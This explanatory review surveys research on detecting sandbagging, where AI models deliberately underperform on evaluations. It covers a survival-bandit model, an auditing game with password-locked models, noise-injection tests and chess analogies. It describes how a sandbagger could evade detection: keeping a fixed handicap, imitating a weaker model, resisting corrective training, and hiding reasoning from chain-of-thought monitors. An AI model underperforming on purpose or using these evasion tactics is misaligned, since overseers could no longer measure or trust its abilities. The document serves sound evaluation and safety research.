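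These were small models following an explicit order, and larger ones may behave differently. A model trying to pass as a weaker one would also have little reason to score below chance. If it can score 80% and the weaker model scores 40%, it only has to lose half its points, and it still scores four times as well as a guesser. Cacioli points out that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking. Testers can treat such a score as strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but they can infer almost nothing from its absence.

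### Strategy and incompetence in a sequence of scores

A tester could check whether the sequence of scores, rather than the answers themselves, suggests that a model is trying to stay under a limit. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) studies this idea in a mathematical model. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. Here the player is an AI agent taking a test of dangerous abilities, and more dangerous responses score higher.

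The agent values dangerous actions, so its reward on each task equals its test score. If its running total reaches a threshold, the testers shut it down and it loses what it has collected. If it stays below the threshold for all 50 tasks, they release it and it can do as it likes for another $T'$ steps. The value of an action during the test is therefore

$$\text{expected reward during the test} + P(\text{passing the test}) \times T' \times \mu$$

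where $\mu$ is the average reward of the most dangerous action. In the simulations, the agent has five actions, with average scores from 2.4 for the safest to 78.4 for the most dangerous. If it expects 1,000 free steps, passing the test is worth 78,400 points. One extra percentage point in the chance of passing is then worth 784 points. With a threshold of 200, this is more than the agent could collect in the entire test, so the best strategy is to hold back.

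With a threshold of 1,000, the agent typically begins with five to ten of the most dangerous actions and then takes safer ones. It switches to the safest action sooner, and sticks to it more closely, when the threshold is 200. The agent underperforms because of its rewards and the rules of the test, without being told to, so its behaviour is closer to the definition of sandbagging than that of a model that is prompted to fail.

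As in the 20-move example, the statistical test divides the probability of the observed scores for an agent that follows the best sandbagging strategy by their probability for an incompetent agent that always takes the safest action. A score of 90, for instance, has a probability of 75% under the most dangerous action and 1% under the safest, so a single score of 90 can be strong evidence of sandbagging.

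Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of each kind. With a threshold of 500, the test separated the two almost perfectly, however much freedom the agent expected afterwards. With thresholds of 200 and 100, the test got worse as the expected freedom grew, and in the strictest case it became almost useless. The paper gives 100 free steps as an example of this failure, but also lists 100 steps among the cases where the test still works reasonably well. A strict threshold makes the sandbagging agent choose the safest action nearly every time. The incompetent agent does the same, so both produce the same scores with the same probability and the ratio stays near one.

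The strictest threshold would also lead the testers to shut down more than half of the harmless agents. Under the paper's probabilities, the incompetent agent occasionally gets a high score too, and its total over 50 tasks averages 120 points. It would reach a total of 100 in about 55% of tests.

The calculation depends on knowing exactly how both kinds of agent behave. The incompetent agent repeats one particular action 50 times, and the sandbagging agent follows the single best strategy in this model. Dyer and colleagues note that an advanced agent might anticipate the statistical test and hold back in a different way. They recommend keeping an agent from learning how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it will have afterwards, because an agent holds back less and is easier to recognise if it underestimates either one.

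### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a realistic trial, a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team prepared five language models, some of which underperformed on certain tests. A second team of three or four evaluators had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had made them.

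Each sandbagging model had a hidden password that restored its full ability, so the organisers could check that the ability was still there. With the password, the model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test. Entering the password is like removing the limit on a weakened engine, except that the evaluators did not have the password. For comparison, they had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that they knew was honest.

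In the final game, the sandbagging models were Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, and Oak, which underperformed only on computer-security challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them, Baobab and Maple, had odd behaviors that did not affect their scores, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument. To classify a model correctly, the evaluators had to put the probability that it was sandbagging at 90% or higher if it was, and at 50% or lower if it was not.

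In the first phase, they had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the networks' internal activity. In the second, they had 80 more hours and could also train the models.

| Model | Truth | Suspicion after phase one | Suspicion after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
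| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators classified one model of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. After the first phase, the evaluators named Cedar as the only model they would deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the evaluators exaggerated their confidence because the rules required 90%, but that does not explain why the evaluators suspected the wrong models.

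Even the correct verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong evidence. Oak was underperforming on the security challenges, and the evaluators were 75% sure of that. But they were 92% sure that it was also underperforming on a general reasoning test, which it was not.

#### Innocent errors that look deliberate

Most of the false alarms came from reading the models' answers and from trying different prompts. An automated program that looked for suspicious patterns flagged Baobab for sandbagging on a science test. It cited impossible arithmetic, explanations that dissolved into gibberish, and a score of 49.9%, which it considered suspiciously close to half. Such senseless errors would be a good reason to suspect a chess engine, but Baobab was not making them on purpose.

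Yew is an even clearer case. It was a copy of the small honest model that the evaluators already had, padded with layers that did nothing, so that it appeared larger. The evaluators expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, they took its ordinary incompetence as a sign of pretence. Chess players who misjudge an opponent's rating could make the same mistake, but they can look up how people at any rating usually play.

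Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The evaluators tried prompts meant to bring out a model's full ability, expecting a sandbagging model to improve more than others. But models that weren't sandbagging also improved, sometimes after prompts that should not have helped, such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew.

#### Imitating a weaker model

The evaluators had done much better in an earlier trial game with five simpler models. They caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no innocent model. In that game, a sandbagging model derived from instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. In the final game, both sandbagging models had learned to reproduce the answers of a real weaker model, and the evaluators found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers.

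Taylor and colleagues conclude that imitation is harder to detect. The two games also differed in that the innocent models had odd habits only in the second. Those habits help explain the false alarms, but not why Cedar looked innocent. The result also fits what happened in chess, where players often took Maia for a human and found the moves of a weakened Stockfish strange. In both cases, errors were easier to spot when a strong player was told or forced to do worse than when it copied someone who really was weaker.

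Looking inside the network gave better evidence. The evaluators trained probes, simple classifiers like those used to read Maia-2's internal state, to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. On many tests, the probes gave clearly higher readings for Cedar than for the honest reference model. But they also produced false alarms on other models and did not work on Oak, and the evaluators did not trust them enough to act on the readings for Cedar.

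#### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the evaluators chose one question that a model had struggled with, trained the model only on a stronger model's correct solution to it, and then repeated the whole test. Cedar improved strongly across several tests and ended up scoring higher than it had with its password. The evaluators ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's security challenges. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

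One demonstration was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised Baobab's score by 10 points on the science test and the honest reference model's by 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always replied the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the example. Training also raised Oak's score by more than the 13 points its password did, so it had evidently taught Oak something as well as removing the limit.

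A hypothetical example shows why this makes detection difficult. Suppose that 10 of 200 models are sandbagging and that training raises the scores of all 10 by at least 10 points. If it does the same for 3 in 10 of the other 190 models, 57 of those will improve too. Only about 15% of the 67 models that improve were sandbagging. A tester who wants to know what the models can do has still succeeded, because all of them now show their ability. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the game, also distinguishes detecting sandbagging from finding out what models can do, but adds that detection remains important because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways.

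Training a model on an example from one test may not reveal an ability it is hiding on another. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its score on the security challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise its security score, which is why the evaluators wrongly became less suspicious of it. The method also requires a correct solution to copy, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research, and permission to train the model, which outside testers often lack. After the game, the researchers tried other methods, including adding noise to the networks, but found no strong evidence that any of them would have let the evaluators win.

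The game involved one team of evaluators and ten models over two rounds, and both sandbagging models in the final came from the same original model. This sample is too small to estimate how often any method succeeds, but it shows that careful evaluators with several weeks' worth of working hours can miss a model that underperforms on many tests at once.

### Underperformance on instruction and by strategy

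In the experiments with real language models, people made the models underperform through a prompt or training. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI Security Institute, object to drawing conclusions about scheming from such experiments. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the behaviour they hoped to see.

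Summerfield and colleagues object that the models in the early sandbagging studies were told to answer wrongly, so they may simply have been following instructions. The studies show that a model is capable of underperforming, but not that it has a propensity to do so without being asked. Summerfield and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to showing a propensity. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It then did worse, and its chain of thought mentioned the need to underperform. But the researchers had still supplied both the goal and the reason to fail.

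The objection is right that neither Cacioli's results nor the auditing game gives any reason to think that models sandbag of their own accord. But both studies test detectors, and the origin of the underperformance matters less for that. Testing a detector requires cases where the correct answer is certain, and only deliberately built cases provide that certainty. If a detector misses a model that researchers have made to underperform, nobody should rely on it to catch one that underperforms without being made to.

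Success with a model trained to underperform is weaker evidence, because a model that underperforms strategically might behave differently. Taylor and colleagues list reasons why a strategic model could be easier or harder to catch. Their models acted on a trained habit, so they didn't need to reason about when and how to fail. A strategic model might have to work this out in its chain of thought, where a monitor could read it. But it might also resist the training that restored Cedar's and Oak's performance, for example by performing well only during training.

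Companies now report on sandbagging in their system cards, the safety documents they publish when they release a model. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging. This is some evidence that the models don't tend to sandbag, since the monitoring covered their ordinary behaviour and not only tests in which they were told to fail. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to detect sandbagging if it occurred.

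OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when researchers pushed the model to evade the programs that monitor its chain of thought, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. It also had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall. The finding therefore concerns what Summerfield and colleagues call capability, but it weakens one of the main hopes for catching a model that has to reason about its strategy.

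Astra also mentioned more often than its predecessor that it might be taking a test. The news site Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made its own test results less informative.

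## Disturbing the player to expose strength held back

If a tester only reads a model's answers, the model can control how badly it does. The tester can also interfere, by making some of the model's moves worse or disturbing its network, and check whether its performance changes as it would for a player that isn't holding back.

### Random moves in a chess game

The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed a test of this kind in an online discussion of sandbagging. A chess agent with a true strength of 3000 aims for a rating of 1500, and the tester occasionally replaces one of its moves with a random one. The agent detects that it has fallen behind and plays better to get back to its target. A player whose true strength is 1500 can't compensate in this way, so its rating falls as soon as the random moves begin. If the tester keeps adding random moves, the agent eventually can't make up for them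 even at full strength, and its rating falls too.

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows the pattern. Suppose a player's rating drops by 20 points for every extra centipawn lost per move. A 3000 player loses 5 centipawns per move on average, a 1500 player loses 80, and a random move loses 240. If the tester replaces a share $r$ of the moves, the ratings are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 1500 - 3200\,r, \qquad R_{\text{full strength}} = 3000 - 4700\,r$$

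The second line falls faster because each random move replaces a better one. The table adds an agent with a fixed handicap. Its true strength is also 3000, but it plays every position like a 1500 player, regardless of the score.

| Share of moves replaced | Honest 1500 player | Agent aiming at 1500 | Level of that agent's own moves | Agent with a fixed handicap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
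| 5% | 1340 | 1500 | 1670 | 1340 |
| 10% | 1180 | 1500 | 1860 | 1180 |
| 20% | 860 | 1500 | 2300 | 860 |
| 30% | 540 | 1500 | 2870 | 540 |
| 40% | 220 | 1120 | 3000 | 220 |

The agent aiming at 1500 can hold its rating until the tester replaces about 32% of its moves, but the tester can detect it long before that because its rating stays steady. With 5% of moves replaced, it still scores 50% against a 1500 opponent, while the honest player scores 28%. A tester would need roughly 50 games to be confident of a difference that size. With 20% replaced, the honest player's expected score is 2.5%, and a handful of games would be enough.

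This comparison requires knowing how much an honest player's performance drops when disturbed. In chess, the tester could find out by disturbing the games of real players rated 1500, but a new language model has no honest counterpart to test. A chess tester can also avoid the problem by having an engine grade only the moves the tester left alone. An honest person might concentrate harder after losing a piece, but not enough to play 800 rating points better.

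### Aiming at a result or keeping a handicap

One reply to Gwern was that a strong agent would notice the interference. A good player whose queen suddenly disappears on move eight knows that something odd has happened. The agent then has no reason to go on aiming for a 1500 rating and can keep the handicap it had before.

Gwern had expected that an agent would find it difficult to match an honest player's decline. It would have to know that it was taking this particular test, which players the tester was comparing it with, and how much worse those players did under the same disturbance. In Gwern's example, an honest player rated 1500 drops to 1300, so the agent has to play exactly 200 points worse. Gwern thought an agent might easily recognise a strange test but would struggle to work out the size of the drop.

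According to the reply, the agent never needs the number. If it can play as a 1500 player would in any position, it only has to keep doing so, and the random moves will lower its rating by the right amount. Its column in the table is identical to the honest player's. On this view, a sensible sandbagger would prioritize consistency over an exact score, so Gwern's test would be only slightly better than an ordinary one.

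The reply is right on this point, and existing programs include both kinds of player. The Go programs that steer towards a close loss play better when they fall behind, so random moves should expose them. Stockfish on a fixed Skill Level and Maia on a fixed rating don't adjust their play to the likely result, so the test would miss them.

An imitator could still respond wrongly, because random moves lead to positions that rarely arise in games between people. Chen and colleagues' strength estimator gave unreliable scores to unusual moves until its training included random ones. The performance of an imitator that had learned only from ordinary games might therefore drop too much or too little after a disturbance. Detecting that would require a precise record of how much honest players' performance drops, and there is again no otherwise identical honest player to compare with.

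Another objection in the reply was that a disturbance too subtle for the agent to notice probably wouldn't produce a useful signal. Playing more games can make up for a weak signal, but even the 5% rate means two random moves in a 40-move game. If a third of legal moves lose a piece, more than half of games with two random moves contain at least one unexplained loss that the agent could notice.

Gwern's test also assumes that the agent is aiming for 1500, not just trying to stay below a limit. A model hiding a dangerous ability from a regulator usually only needs to score low enough. Random errors lower its score further, so it has no reason to make up for them. The simulated agent in Dyer and colleagues' study is an exception. It collects reward during the test, so if the tester cancelled some of its points, it should use the extra room below the threshold to earn more.

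The method also does not suit most tests of language models. Testers usually ask each question in a separate conversation, so the model cannot see a running score or repair earlier damage. It could fail a fixed share of the questions, but it could not react to a disturbance in another conversation. In long tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, a tester could do something closer to playing random moves by replacing one of the model's commands and watching how well it recovers.

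### Noise inside the model

Gwern made this proposal in reply to an earlier comment, which suggested adding noise inside the model. Noise normally makes a network perform worse, but if a model is holding back, the noise might disrupt whatever causes that before it damages the ability itself, and the score would rise. The commenter had found that adding small amounts of noise to under 1% of a model's activations (the intermediate values it computes) noticeably lowered its performance. The commenter later tried the idea at a hackathon and called the first results promising.

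Gwern preferred to disturb the moves because the tester then needs no access to the network. The effect of internal noise also depends on its type and where the tester adds it. Some models might be entirely unaffected because their developers trained them to tolerate noise, for instance to run on energy-saving hardware.

Tice and colleagues turned the idea into a detection method in December 2024. They added Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Taylor and colleagues summarise the outcome: the noise sometimes raised the score of a sandbagging model, for some random draws, while honest models tended to get worse. The measure is the improvement ratio,

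$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

A model that scores 40% without noise and reaches 50% at the best noise level has a ratio of 1.25.

A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, shows more clearly what the noise disrupts. It tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 350 school mathematics problems. One prompt told the model to reason step by step, and another told it to be much worse at maths than normal. The experiment ran each prompt with ten random draws of noise, each scaled to five strengths.

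When the model was prompted to sandbag, some random draws of noise raised its accuracy and others did not. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score and a larger amount of the same noise raised it, so a tester who tried only one noise level could easily have missed the effect.

The model usually did badly by skipping the reasoning and guessing. Its accuracy closely followed how often it did this, which suggests that the noise helped mainly by making the model show its working again. In that case the tester hardly needs the noise, because anyone who reads the answer can see that the working is missing. The model sometimes made a single subtle mistake in otherwise sound working, but the experiment doesn't show separately whether noise removed those mistakes.

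### The auditing team's results

After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak, which they knew by then to be the sandbagging models. They used low-rank noise, which changes the weights in a more restricted pattern than disturbing each one independently.

The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 (with a spread of 0.116) on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 (with a spread of 0.076) on tasks where they were not. The difference is statistically significant but of little use for judging a single task. If the ratios follow bell curves with these spreads as standard deviations, a cut-off of 1.11 would catch about 45% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 17% of the others.

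Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on a reasoning test and a science test, but the noise often helped almost as much when Cedar had its password and was no longer holding back. The team had typically seen ratios of about 2 in models that sandbagged because a prompt told them to. Noise therefore seems to interfere with following an instruction much more than with a trained habit. The method is also expensive, because the tester has to repeat the whole test for many noise levels and random draws, and even one run of a long task can cost a lot.

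Some of the apparent improvement may be due to chance, because the ratio uses the best result from several runs. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and the noise changes only which answers happen to be right. The best of ten noisy runs will then average about 58%, or 1.15 times the expected score, even though the model isn't holding back any ability. With 1,000 questions, the ratio falls to about 1.05. A tester can reduce the problem by choosing the best noise setting on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another.

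### Whether honest models decline gradually

Proposals for safety cases, which are structured arguments that deploying an AI system carries an acceptable risk, now include noise tests. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider how a company might argue that a model cannot manipulate its employees. Low scores on manipulation tests support that argument only if the model was trying to do well. They therefore recommend testing the model under increasing noise, on the premise that a model with limited ability gets gradually worse while a sandbagging one often improves at first. They cite Tice and colleagues for this, and caution that existing methods cannot rule out sandbagging with certainty.

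Neither half of the premise holds in general. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to lower a model's score to chosen levels, using weight noise as one of their methods. Qwen3.5-4B normally got 90% of a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions right. As they increased the noise, its accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% and then suddenly collapsed, with no usable levels in between.

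A sudden collapse in the score would not by itself cause a false alarm, because the tester is looking for a rise. But it leaves only a narrow range of noise levels that could expose sandbagging. If the noise needed to disrupt the sandbagging is close to the amount that destroys the ability, the score may never rise, or may rise only at a level between two that the tester tried.

False alarms are the more serious problem. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that random changes to the weights often improve models that aren't hiding any ability. They measured the share of random changes that raised a score by at least a given margin in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share grew with model size, and on some tasks most changes helped. Larger models, which testers worry about most, may therefore be the most likely to cause false alarms.

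Even if few random changes improve an honest model, a tester who tries many is likely to find one that does. If 5% of random changes improve the model by the margin the tester is looking for, at least one of 20 will do so 64% of the time.

Gan and Isola considered and rejected hidden sandbagging as an explanation for their results. Their best evidence is OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform. They made 5,000 randomly altered copies, kept the 50 that did best on training questions, and combined their answers by vote. This raised the base model's score on a mathematics test from 31.3% to 59.3%. Voting among repeated answers from the unaltered model raised it only to 36.2%, so most of the gain did not come from voting. A tester who adds noise without selecting the best copies should expect much smaller gains.

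Some improvements come from better formatting rather than ability. In Gan and Isola's breakdown for a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, 19.0% of the answers became correct only because the format was now right, and 12.3% because the model now solved the problem. A model that isn't sandbagging can therefore look as if it were, just because it put its answer in the wrong place.

Random changes that helped on one task tended to hurt on others. A single random change that raised a model's scores on many unrelated tests would therefore be better evidence of sandbagging than one that raised its score on only one test. This might expose a model like Cedar, but a model like Oak, which held back on only one kind of task, would look much like an honest model that happened to benefit from the change.

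A tester who knows how a model is underperforming can do better with a precise correction than with noise. Gan and colleagues also weakened Qwen3.5-4B by training it on a smaller model's answers and then adjusting how strongly that training affected it. At one setting its accuracy was 53%, and 70% of the new errors were the answer D. They estimated how far the training had shifted the model's preferences among the four letters and subtracted that shift on other questions. Accuracy rose to 73%, recovering more than half of the loss, and D's share of the errors fell to 13%. The correction worked only because the model had taken the crude shortcut of favoring D. The same training also lowered its score on tasks that required calling software tools, but there its errors closely resembled the smaller model's.

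### Whether a model can notice the noise

The objection that a strong chess agent would notice random moves may also apply to internal noise. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, added noise to its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which one. With enough noise, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most were always right.

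The models could also recognise noise when Fornasiere and colleagues showed them only one sentence, with nothing to compare it with. When the sentence was undisturbed, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the upper end of the noise range, most models reported one at least 95.9% of the time. The researchers limited the noise to levels at which the models still answered easy comprehension questions with at least 95% accuracy, so a model can detect noise that leaves its basic understanding intact.

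These models had been prepared to look for the noise, which affected only one sentence in an otherwise normal prompt. Noise in the weights may be harder to recognise because it affects everything the model processes, leaving nothing normal to compare it with. Detecting it might also help a sandbagging model less than detecting random moves helps the chess agent. Random moves don't affect the agent's judgement, so it can always return to a fixed handicap, but noise in the weights may damage the part of the network that maintains the handicap.
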